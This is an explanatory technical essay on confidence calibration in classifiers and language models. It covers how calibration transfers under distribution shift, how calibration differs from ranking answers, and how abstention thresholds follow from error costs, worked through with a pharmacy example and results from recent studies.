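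Other researchers train the model itself to state a calibrated confidence, hoping that the calibration will generalize. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on maths problems with numerical answers. The models stated one confidence before reasoning and another after answering, and training rewarded confidences close to the actual success rate. The paper then tested the post-answer confidence, without further training, on GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that were very hard for both models).

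| Test | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (as trained) | 78.0% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57.0% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 4.9% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

Some of the calibration carried over. Before this training, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.419 on GPQA, 0.276 on TriviaQA and 0.720 on SimpleQA. But after training, the ECE was still about three to eighteen times as high as on maths, except for the larger model on GPQA. The maths figures are slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose which version of each model to keep using those same maths questions. On SimpleQA, where both models got about 95% of the questions wrong, their confidence was still off by 30 and 40 percentage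 points on average.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found a related pattern in 11 LLMs, which were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. We would expect this if confidence changes less from task to task than accuracy does. The 0.9 score in the pharmacy is an extreme case because it doesn't change at all.

A low ECE on the original task is a poor guide to whether a method will stay calibrated on other tasks. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Qwen3-8B, all trained on maths. One, called RLCR, uses reinforcement learning to make the model state its own confidence. Another trains a small separate network to predict from the model's internal states whether an answer is right. On maths tests their ECEs were almost identical, at 0.105 and 0.103. On factual questions,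 RLCR's ECE rose to 0.354, while the separate network's was 0.104.

The researchers suggest that the separate network did well because it learned from answers produced throughout the model's training, including many early failures. A similar network that learned only from the finished model's answers went from 0.120 on maths to 0.176 on factual questions. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also found that RLCR training on maths left Qwen3-8B well calibrated on a maths contest but poorly calibrated on factual questions.

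*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a way to calibrate confidence without knowing the correct answers. The method asks the model each held-out question twice, records whether the two answers agree, and fits the confidence score to predict agreement. One version rescales the probabilities the model assigns to its words, while the other first learns a new score from the model's internal state.

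When the held-out and test questions came from the same maths dataset, the learned score and the rescaled probabilities both had an average ECE of about 0.045. Fitting them on one maths dataset and testing them on another raised this to 0.095 for the learned score and 0.140 for the rescaled probabilities. Rescaling made calibration worse there, since the unscaled probabilities had an ECE of 0.101. When the shift was between sets of general questions, both methods got worse (the learned score went from 0.119 to 0.157) but still beat the unscaled probabilities, at 0.290. Both also helped across groups of languages within one maths test, with ECEs of 0.076 and 0.081 against 0.135 unscaled.

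Zollo and colleagues prove that their method's predictions of agreement become calibrated as the held-out set grows, but they note that the proof no longer applies under shift. They also tried asking each question 100 times at deployment and using the rate of agreement as the confidence. This second method's ECE hardly changed under shift, because the method fits nothing in advance that would need to transfer to new inputs. However, generating 100 extra answers per question would be impractical for most operators.

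Calibration can also fail to carry over from one AI agent to another. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines predictors that estimate from a coding agent's first steps whether it will succeed, so that an operator can stop a run early. Cao trained the predictors on nine agents and tested them on a tenth, holding out each of the ten agents in turn. Across all ten, the average confidence in predicted successes was 1.9 percentage points above the actual success rate. For gpt-5-mini the gap was 18.6 points, with confidence averaging 97% while 78% of the runs succeeded.

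Label shift could be part of the reason, since some agents succeed less often. Cao applied the odds correction described above, using each agent's true success rate, which a real operator wouldn't have. For predicted failures, the gap across all agents fell from 0.106 to 0.042. For gpt-5-mini's predicted successes, it fell only to 0.142, so that agent also differed in something other than its success rate. Cao found no general failure across agents, and the gpt-5-mini result did not recur on a second benchmark. However, an operator who moves a predictor to one new agent can't rely on an average over ten.

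### When the ranking fails as well

In most of these tests, confidence still helped separate right answers from wrong ones after the shift. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, in which a system answers a medical question directly if its confidence is high, and otherwise looks up documents and tries again. The confidence score was the difference in probability between the model's top two options.

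Qwen2.5-32B answered 500 questions from each of three tests. On MedQA, which has four-option questions from the US medical licensing exam, its accuracy without documents was 72.2% and its AUROC was 0.781. On MMLU-Pro's health and biology questions, the figures were 80.8% and 0.891. On MedXpertQA, which has ten-option questions for specialists, accuracy fell to 14.8% and AUROC fell to 0.506, which is practically chance. The number of options can't explain the whole drop, because some of the MMLU-Pro questions also have ten.

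Looking up documents helped most on the specialist questions, where doing it every time raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%. The model's confidence did not indicate which questions needed it. Even when the confidence cut-off was chosen with hindsight, the best policy was to look up documents for every question.

The study describes the confidence as "well calibrated" on the easier tests, but its evidence is the AUROC, which measures discrimination. It reports no ECE, so it doesn't show whether the scores were calibrated on any of the three tests.

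The samples are small and the tables are not fully consistent. With 74 right answers among the 500 specialist questions, the AUROC of 0.506 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so a weak signal could still be present. A second table, based on 200 of the specialist questions, gives 0.391 for the same score, and a third gives 0.45. The counts of questions that documents helped or hurt also don't add up to the reported changes in accuracy. In every version, confidence was useful on the licensing exam and close to useless or misleading on the specialist test.

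She and colleagues then tested five larger models, asking each to state its confidence on 200 questions per test.

| Model | Wrong answers on MedQA, out of 200 | AUROC on MedQA | Accuracy on MedXpertQA | AUROC on MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 11 | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 26 | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8 | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
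| Kimi-K2.6 | 18 | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |

The results are mixed across the five models, although the researchers conclude that the pattern holds for all of them. On MedQA, three models' confidence was useful for ranking right answers above wrong ones. Those three lost most of that ranking on the specialist questions, though Qwen3.7-Plus kept a weak one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 had no clear ranking even on MedQA. The MedQA figures are also uncertain, because an AUROC that compares 192 right answers with 8 wrong ones can easily be off by 0.2. The two experiments also don't measure quite the same thing, since these models stated their confidence in words while the first one was scored by its option probabilities.

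### A distorted signal and an absent one

A shift can make confidence scores inaccurate but leave their ranking of answers useful, or it can ruin the ranking as well. The smaller CALIBER model shows both. When it moved from maths to TriviaQA, its ECE tripled but its AUROC stayed at 0.81, so labelled trivia questions would be enough to learn how its stated confidence maps to accuracy. On GPQA the ECE was similar, but the AUROC fell to 0.585, so even perfectly corrected scores would be of little help in deciding which answers to trust.

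If right and wrong answers have exactly the same distribution of scores $S$, no correction that uses only the score can tell them apart. For any function $g$, they also have the same distribution of $g(S)$, so the AUROC of the corrected score remains 0.5. Recalibration can still bring the ECE down to zero. For example, if 15% of specialist answers are right, it can assign each of them a confidence of 15%.

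She and colleagues report trying five corrections on the specialist questions, but their results table lists only four, plus the uncorrected score. The best correction reached an AUROC of 0.507. Two of the four could not have helped, because reversing the order of the scores turns an AUROC of 0.506 into 0.494 by definition, and stretching the scores without changing their order leaves it at 0.506. The other two also used how much each question resembled the licensing exam. This showed that the specialist questions were different, but not which of them the model would get wrong.

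When a system's confidence doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones, it needs a new source of evidence about the answer. More answers from the same model may not be enough. On the 200 specialist questions, agreement among five attempts had an AUROC of 0.522, where 0.5 is chance, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake.

### What the proposed repairs assume

One proposal is to demand calibration within many groups of inputs at once, which researchers call multicalibration. For every group $G$ in a chosen list and every confidence $p$, a share $p$ of the answers to inputs in $G$ with that confidence must be right. In the pharmacy, the model would have to give the familiar questions 0.95 and the unfamiliar ones 0.45. A change in the mix would then do no harm. If the groups don't overlap and together cover all inputs, the accuracy at confidence $p$ in the new population is

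$$\sum_G q(G \mid p)\,\Pr(\text{right} \mid p, G) = \sum_G q(G \mid p)\,p = p,$$

whatever the new shares $q(G \mid p)$ are. The operator doesn't need to know in advance how the mix will change.

The protection covers only the groups on the list, and only while accuracy within each group stays the same. It also needs labelled examples from every group. With 100 unfamiliar questions sorted into ten bins, the bound for binned scores given earlier guarantees an expected ECE of no more than about 22 percentage points, which is a very weak guarantee. Kinds of question that nobody anticipated, or that never appeared in the held-out set, get no protection.

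Reweighting needs less preparation, because the operator can wait until the shift happens and then estimate the new mix from unlabelled inputs. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) lists uses beyond covariate and label shift, including biased sampling and changes in subgroup proportions. But inputs common in the new population must not be vanishingly rare in the old one, a usual condition stated in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020). Otherwise the weight $q(x)/p(x)$ is enormous or undefined.

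Precision falls long before that point. With weights of 0.56 and 5, the pharmacy's 1,000 held-out answers are only about as informative as 360 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. The move from the licensing exam to the specialist exam is worse, because a held-out set of licensing questions may contain hardly any that resemble the specialist ones. This is a problem even though the assumption about the relation between input and answer holds, since the right answer to a question doesn't depend on which exam it appears in.

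A separate detector works best in that situation, since very unusual inputs are the easiest to spot. It estimates whether an input is unlike the training data, and the system sends such inputs to a person whatever their confidence score. In the half-and-half mix, suppose a detector catches 80% of the unfamiliar questions and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones. The model then answers 550 of the 1,000 questions, and its error rate falls from 30% to 14%. However, the system withholds the other 450 answers, of which about 228 would have been right.

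The detector has to recognize unfamiliar inputs in the future, but its designers can test it only on examples they already have. Ovadia and colleagues note that some detectors rely on a known set of unfamiliar examples, or on training with an extra "none of the above" class. These methods assume that new inputs will resemble the chosen examples. Using the classifier's own uncertainty as the detector avoids that assumption, but it works only if uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, and often it doesn't. *Trust Issues* (2020) found this uncertainty unreliable for detecting unfamiliar records in medical tables. No detector that uses only inputs can detect that the hospital has changed its first-choice drug.

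A model can also be right on unfamiliar inputs. She and her colleagues recommend using confidence only in areas where someone has tested it, and looking up documents by default everywhere else. This avoids relying on confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones where it may not, and it suits a system where extra lookups use few resources. Even with documents, though, the model got 74% of the specialist questions wrong, so a hospital would need a person to answer them.

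The most direct check is to label some of the new inputs. If a pharmacist checks 100 randomly chosen recent answers with a score of 0.9, a calibrated model should have about 90 right, give or take 6. In the half-and-half mix, the pharmacist would find about 70. This method works for every kind of shift, including a changed relation between question and answer, but only after the new questions have started to arrive.

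## Does better calibration make a model better at choosing when to answer?

Better calibration helps a model choose when to answer only if it changes which answers have the highest confidence. Many recalibration methods change the confidence scores without changing their order.

### Three models with the same answers

Suppose three models give the same answers to 1,000 questions, get 700 right, and differ only in their confidence. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives 0.9 to half of the answers and 0.5 to the other half, and its accuracy matches its confidence exactly, with 450 right answers in the first half and 250 in the second. Model C gives 0.99 to the first half and 0.98 to the second.

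| Model | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Error rate, all answered | Error rate, 500 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 30% | 30% |
| B | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.74 | 30% | 10% |
| C | 0.99 or 0.98 | 0.285 | 0.74 | 30% | 10% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but an operator who wants it to answer only 500 questions has to pick them at random. Jais came close to this on the Arabic medical questions. Model C is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.99 on its scores selects the same 500 answers as a threshold of 0.9 on model B's. Replacing C's scores with B's would reduce the ECE to zero without improving selection. Replacing A's scores with B's would leave the ECE at zero but cut the error rate on the 500 selected answers by two thirds.

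### Why recalibration usually keeps the order

The comparison between B and C is a case of a general rule. Let $\kappa(x)$ be the confidence score and $g$ a strictly increasing function, so that a higher old score always becomes a higher new score. Then for any threshold $\theta$,

$$\kappa(x) \ge \theta \iff g(\kappa(x)) \ge g(\theta).$$

An operator who moves the threshold from $\theta$ to $g(\theta)$ therefore answers exactly the same inputs as before, with the same errors. This is true of every threshold, so the whole risk-coverage curve is unchanged. The AUROC is also unchanged, because it depends only on which of two answers has the higher score. This argument does not cover recalibration that gives different scores the same new value, as binning does.

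Recalibrating a model without adjusting its threshold can make calibration look more useful than it is. With a threshold of 0.9, model C answers all 1,000 questions and gets 30% wrong. If the operator recalibrates C to match B but keeps the threshold, C answers 500 questions and gets 10% of those wrong. Raising C's threshold to 0.99 without recalibrating would have done the same. The advantage of a calibrated score is that the operator can read an answer's risk directly from it.

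Temperature scaling follows the rule exactly when there are two options. With more options it can change the order. If $d_j$ is the distance between the highest logit and the logit of option $j$, the confidence at temperature $T$ is

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-d_j/T}},$$

where the sum runs over all the options except the top one. At low temperatures the closest rival dominates the sum. At high temperatures every option counts, and the order of inputs approaches the order of their total distances.

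Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three options. The first input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, so the top option leads both others by 1. The second has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3, so the top option leads the others by 0.1 and 3. The first input has the higher confidence at $T = 1$ (0.576 against 0.512), but the second has the higher confidence at $T = 3$ (0.428 against 0.411).

How often temperature scaling swaps the confidence ranking of two inputs depends on the model and the number of options. Some researchers argue that swaps are extremely rare because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't show that swaps are rare, because two inputs trade places whenever one of those temperatures lies between 1 and the fitted temperature.

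### Calibration and separation in the Brier score

Some measures, such as the Brier score, depend on both calibration and ranking, so a better score doesn't show which of the two improved. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better.

Group the answers by score. Let $w_s$ be the share of answers with score $s$, $a_s$ their accuracy, and $a$ the accuracy of the model as a whole. Within one group, the average squared difference is $(s - a_s)^2 + a_s(1 - a_s)$: the squared calibration error plus the variance of the outcomes. The within-group variances average out to the total variance, $a(1-a)$, minus the variance between groups. Putting these together gives

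$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_s w_s (s - a_s)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_s w_s (a_s - a)^2}_{\text{separation}} \; + \; a(1-a).$$

| Model | Calibration error | Separation | $a(1-a)$ | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| B | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.170 |
| C | 0.119 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.289 |

Model C has the worst Brier score, although it selects much better than A. A strictly increasing recalibration can change only the calibration term, because it leaves the groups the same. The separation term also doesn't depend on whether higher scores go with higher accuracy. If model B swapped its two scores, separation would still be 0.040 and the calibration term would rise to 0.16, but an operator selecting by score would have the model answer the half of the questions it gets right less often.

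*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives a starker example with two models that predict stock movements. The first is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. The second is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. The second model has an ECE of 0.4 and a worse Brier score than the first, yet an investor who acts only on its 0.6 predictions never makes a mistake.

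### What keeps a model from a perfect ranking

The three models above each get 70% of their answers right, so a model that ranked all its right answers above its wrong ones would make no errors at an answer rate of 50%. At that rate, Model A's accuracy is 30 percentage points below 100%, and the accuracy of B and C is 10 points below. Rabanser and Papernot call this shortfall the selective-classification gap and bound it by the sum of five terms.

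For yes-or-no questions, let $\eta$ be the probability that the right answer to an input is "yes", and $\eta_h$ the probability that the model's answer is right. Let $A_c$ be the inputs the system answers at answer rate $c$, and $A_c^\star$ an equally large set with the highest values of $\eta_h$. The first three terms are

$$\varepsilon_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}[1 - \max(\eta, 1-\eta) \mid A_c],$$
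$$\varepsilon_{\text{capacity}} = \mathbb{E}[\max(\eta, 1-\eta) - \eta_h \mid A_c],$$
$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}[\eta_h \mid A_c^\star] - \mathbb{E}[\eta_h \mid A_c].$$

Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the answered inputs, for example because experts disagree about them. Model capacity is the accuracy lost because the model falls short of that classifier. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs. (The paper prints the capacity term as the average of $|\eta_h - \eta|$, which is zero whenever the model answers "yes", even wrongly. The version here follows its description in words.)

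The fourth term is sampling noise, $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of test examples, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails and $C$ is a constant. The fifth covers distribution shift and practical flaws, such as incomplete training or a threshold chosen on a small held-out set. If the operator aims to answer half of the inputs and sets the threshold on 1,000 examples, the actual answer rate will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points.

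Suppose each question in the better half has a 90% chance of a right answer and each question in the other half has a 50% chance. At an answer rate of 50%, model B has no ranking error, and its 10-point gap comes entirely from noise and capacity. Model A has a ranking error of 20 points, and its noise and capacity terms add up to 30, so the bound is 50 points, although the actual gap is 30. The terms can overlap, so their sum is only an upper limit on the gap.

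An order-preserving recalibration changes none of the first three terms, since the model gives the same answers and the system answers the same inputs. Rabanser and Papernot trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. They compared raw confidence with temperature scaling and with two methods that can reorder answers more freely. These were self-adaptive training, which adds an "abstain" class and relabels uncertain training examples as the model learns, and an ensemble of five networks. The full figures are in Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), where "gap" means the average gap over all answer rates.

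| Method | Small network: gap | ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

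For the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. Self-adaptive training produced a smaller gap than temperature scaling, even though its ECE was much higher, at 0.116. The ensemble had the smallest gap on all three networks. Some of that advantage may not come from better ranking, because ensembles are usually more accurate and this measure of the gap depends on accuracy.

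Rabanser and Papernot also trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features, to test whether the confidence scores left out useful information. On CIFAR-100, the network picked up much that raw and temperature-scaled confidence lacked, but little that the confidence of the ensemble or the self-adaptive model lacked. An operator could use the same test to check whether a better score is possible before training an ensemble.

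### Why other studies found that calibration helps

Published results on calibration and error detection conflict. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found most calibration methods useless or harmful for detecting a classifier's mistakes, because they often made its confidence in right and wrong answers more similar. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) adds that these methods often reduce overconfidence by matching average confidence to accuracy, which is all model A achieves. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general conclusion and argues that suitable calibration techniques can help in certain tasks.

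The largest body of evidence for calibration comes from Galil and colleagues, who measured 523 classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Temperature scaling improved the AUROC of most of them. Those that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, which sharpens the probabilities, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested 84 ImageNet classifiers. They scored how well each classifier's confidence ranked correct predictions above wrong ones, from 0 for a perfect order to 1 for a random one. Ordinary temperature scaling improved the score of EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate classifier with unusually poor ranking, from 0.44 to 0.35. Choosing the temperature to improve selection instead of calibration lowered it to 0.20. The older VGG16 scored 0.18 with or without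 temperature scaling, and nothing else they tried improved it noticeably.

The difference comes from the many options that each have almost no chance of being right. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes labels two photos. For the first, every other class is 7 logits below the top class. For the second, one class is only 0.5 below and the rest are 12 below. The first photo looks safer to answer, but its other 999 classes together get nearly half of the probability, so its confidence at $T = 1$ is 0.52, compared with 0.62 for the second. At $T = 0.5$, the classes far below the top get almost no probability, even together, and the confidences become 0.999 and 0.73.

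This is a form of underconfidence. Cattelan and Silva found that underconfident classifiers gained most from such corrections, while overconfident ones often ranked their answers well already. They suspect that the problem comes from training techniques such as label smoothing, which trains a classifier to leave a little probability for wrong classes.

Their best correction subtracts the average logit, divides by a measure of the logits' overall size that gives more weight to the largest, and uses the highest result as the score. It improved the confidence ranking for 58 of the 84 classifiers. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, no threshold on the raw confidence could bring the error rate below 5%, but with a corrected score the model could answer 55% of the photos with an error rate of 2%. The corrections that were best for selection did not reliably improve calibration and sometimes harmed it.

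The conflicting results can all be right. Temperature scaling can improve selection when a model has many options and gives too much probability to the unlikely ones. Multiple-choice questions for LLMs usually have few options, and the fitted temperatures in Mariya's tests were far above 1, so we expect little benefit there. Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 results show that even having 100 classes does not guarantee a benefit.

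Calibration methods that retrain the model can change its answers as well as its confidence. Galil and colleagues found that distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, nearly always improved AUROC and usually improved ECE. According to Cattelan and Silva, Zhu and colleagues' results show that label smoothing makes mistakes harder to detect.

Whether better calibration goes with better ranking also depends on which models are studied. Across all 523 classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that better ranking tended to go with lower ECE, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation was −0.74 among 33 classifiers of the ResNet family, but +0.76 among 28 of the XCiT family, where models that ranked better tended to be worse calibrated.

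A stricter kind of calibration does guarantee good selection. It requires the confidence for each input to equal the probability that the answer to that input is right, and no other score can then rank the answers better. Ordinary calibration requires this only on average across inputs with the same score. Under the assumed 90% and 50% chances, only model B meets the stricter standard. Calibrating within groups of inputs, as multicalibration does, can therefore improve the ranking if the groups differ in accuracy.

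### A clinical study of 25 conditions

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) seems to link poor calibration directly to poor selection. The study tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. For each condition, the researchers withheld the most uncertain predictions and used AUROC to measure how well the remaining ones distinguished patients with the condition from patients without it. This AUROC does not compare right answers with wrong ones.

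Withholding predictions made the main model, MedFuse, worse on average. Its AUROC was 0.739 when it made every prediction but averaged 0.705 across answer rates. The drop was largest for conditions with a high calibration error among the patients who had them. This relationship was statistically significant for all three models that combined records with X-rays.

The attempts to fix the problem do not support a simple link between overall calibration and selective performance. Temperature scaling lowered MedFuse's ECE slightly, from 2.1 to 2.0 percentage points, and left the selective AUROC at 0.705. This is expected from the order argument, since each condition is a yes-or-no question. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised the selective AUROC to 0.764, but also more than doubled the ECE to 4.9 points. The gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

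The study's measure of calibration error also complicates the result, because it groups patients by whether they turned out to have the condition. Suppose 8% of patients have a condition and a model gives every patient a probability of 8%. The model is perfectly calibrated but can't tell patients apart. Since it predicts "no" with 92% confidence for everyone, its calibration error is 92 points among patients who have the condition and 8 points among those who don't. The study's records-only model shows nearly this pattern for one condition, with errors of 91.6 and 6.9 points and an overall ECE of 0.6. A high error on this measure can therefore mean that a model separates patients poorly, even if its probabilities are accurate.

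The withholding rule could also be part of the problem. When a condition is rare, most predicted probabilities are well below 50%, so the most uncertain predictions are those for the patients with the highest predicted risk. Withholding those predictions removes many of the patients the model was supposed to find. Lechuga López and colleagues report that performance collapses at extreme thresholds, where the remaining patients are nearly all of one kind. The study gives strong reason not to judge selection by overall ECE, but it does not show that recalibrating the probabilities would fix selection.

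### Improving the ranking in language models

Rabanser and Papernot ran a small test on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, with multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but not the gap. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the model lowered both.

Increasing model size from 4 to 12 billion parameters also reduced the average gap on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 0.107 to 0.082. But accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5%, so the smaller gap is not clear evidence of better ranking.

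Asking a model the same question in a different form takes less compute than training an ensemble. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that answered about half of their multiple-choice questions correctly. Ranking answers by entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the options, gave an AUROC of 0.682. They then shifted every option by one position, ran the model again and used the disagreement between the two runs as the score. This raised the AUROC to 0.732, and combining the disagreement score with the original confidence raised it to 0.742.

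One plausible reason is that small models partly choose by position, as Jais did when it favored option C. Reordering the options exposes answers that depend on position. A second run isn't always informative, though. When Khan and T compared the model with a copy stored at lower numerical precision, the AUROC was 0.684, practically the same as for entropy alone. Agreement among five attempts also helped little on the specialist medical questions described earlier.

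In the same experiment, recalibration reduced calibration error but did not make the model better at choosing when to answer. The model's raw highest probability had an ECE of 0.181, while a correction fitted to entropy had an ECE of 0.032. The AUROC stayed at 0.682 because the correction relabels the entropy values without changing their order.

The extra run also takes compute, which matters if the operator could use it elsewhere. Khan and T used each score to decide which questions to pass on to a model almost three times as large. Choosing by disagreement between option orders worked better when both methods passed on the same share of questions. Once they counted the compute for the second run, ranking by entropy worked better, because the compute it saved could be used to send more questions to the larger model.

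## How much abstention is too much?

A good ranking shows an operator which answers to withhold first. How many to withhold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, which the model's scores don't measure.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the pharmacy counts a right answer as a gain of 1 point, a wrong answer as a loss of $L$ points and a withheld answer as 0. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it is worth $p - L(1-p)$ points on average. This is more than 0 when

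$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 1$, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. This threshold rises to 80% with $L = 4$ and 90% with $L = 9$. With $L = 0$, wrong answers carry no penalty, so any guess is worth making.

Researchers call this Chow's rule and usually write it in terms of costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) compares the extra cost of abstaining over a right answer with the extra cost of a wrong answer over a right one. In the pharmacy, a right answer costs −1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer $L$, so these differences are 1 and $1+L$. Dividing the first by the second gives $1/(1+L)$, the highest probability of error at which answering is at least as good as abstaining.

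Abstaining usually costs something too, such as a reviewer's time. If each withheld question costs $c$ points, answering pays when $p - L(1-p) > -c$, or

$$p > \frac{L-c}{1+L}.$$

With $L = 4$ and $c = 1$, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If $c$ is as large as $L$, the system should answer everything, because a mistake is no worse than a check.

This formula leaves out the value of the reviewer's own answer. Suppose a pharmacist answers each withheld question, is right with probability $q$ and spends time worth $h$ points on it. Abstaining is then worth $q - L(1-q) - h$, and the threshold becomes $q - h/(1+L)$. If the pharmacist is right 98% of the time and spends time worth half a point, the threshold is 0.73 when $L = 1$ and 0.88 when $L = 4$. If $h$ were zero, the threshold would be 0.98 for any $L$, since the question should go to whoever is more likely to be right.

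### What the rule implies for Qwen

Mariya's error rates for Qwen on the English medical questions are enough to apply the rule. The table gives the results per 1,000 questions, with withheld answers counted as 0.

| Answer rate | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Net value, $L = 1$ | Net value, $L = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 561 | 439 | 0 | 122 | −1,195 |
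| 80% | 491 | 309 | 70 | 182 | −744 |
| 60% | 415 | 185 | 146 | 230 | −324 |
| 40% | 313 | 87 | 248 | 226 | −34 |
| 20% | 180 | 20 | 381 | 161 | 102 |

The best answer rate in the table is 60% when $L = 1$ and 20% when $L = 4$. When we split the questions into fifths, from most to least confident, Qwen's accuracy was 90%, 66%, 51%, 38% and 35%. The best answer rate is higher when $L = 1$ because three of those fifths are above the 50% accuracy it requires, while only one is above the 80% that $L = 4$ requires.

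At an answer rate of 20%, Qwen withholds 381 answers that would have been right. That is too many if $L = 1$, because Qwen scores about 70 points less than it would at the best rate. If $L = 4$, 20% is the only rate in the table that does better than switching the model off. An operator who copied the 60% rate from a setting where errors do little harm to one where they do a lot would lose 324 points instead of gaining 230.

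### Why the rule needs probabilities

The table required only a ranking and some labelled questions, but applying the formula directly to a score requires the score to be calibrated. With $L = 4$, an operator who treated Qwen's raw confidence as the probability of being right would answer everything above 0.8. Many of those answers had a confidence above 0.99, but only 66% of these were right, and this group alone would lose about 496 points per 1,000 questions.

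Temperature scaling mostly fixes this. In one of Mariya's test splits, 12% of the scaled scores were above 0.8, and 92% of those answers were right, for a gain of about 74 points. This is less than the 102 points in the table because the highest scaled scores were somewhat too low, so the operator would withhold answers worth giving.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on whether a probability is above or below the threshold, so the score doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule accepts an answer whether its chance of being right is 88% or 96%.

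According to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are inexact estimates, as they nearly always are. The practical alternative is to choose the threshold from measured results on held-out questions, as in the table. This works even with a badly calibrated score, as it did for model C, but the operator has to repeat the measurement when the questions change.

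### What happens to the withheld questions

So far the cost of abstaining has been the same for every question, but in practice it rises as the system withholds more. If a review takes five minutes, the 400 questions withheld at an answer rate of 60% take 33 hours, and the 800 withheld at 20% take 67. A pharmacy with 33 hours of review time can't review all 800, whatever $L$ is, so some would wait or go unanswered. Its best option is to review the 400 questions with the lowest confidence, which requires only that the confidence scores rank the questions well.

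Each review also tends to catch fewer errors as the model abstains more. Withholding the 20% of answers in which Qwen is least confident catches 130 errors per 1,000 questions. Lowering the answer rate from 40% to 20% adds the same number of reviews but catches only 67 more errors. The share of withheld answers that would have been right rises from 35% at an answer rate of 80% to 48% at an answer rate of 20%.

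People who see many needless warnings tend to stop paying attention to them, a problem known in hospitals as alarm fatigue. Suppose the pharmacy flags 400 of 1,000 questions, and pharmacists see the model's answers to those questions and correct 95% of the mistakes in them. About 197 errors then reach the nurses, nearly all in answers that nobody checked. If the pharmacy flags 800 questions instead, and alarm fatigue causes the pharmacists to correct less than 58% of the mistakes in the flagged answers, more than 197 errors reach the nurses.

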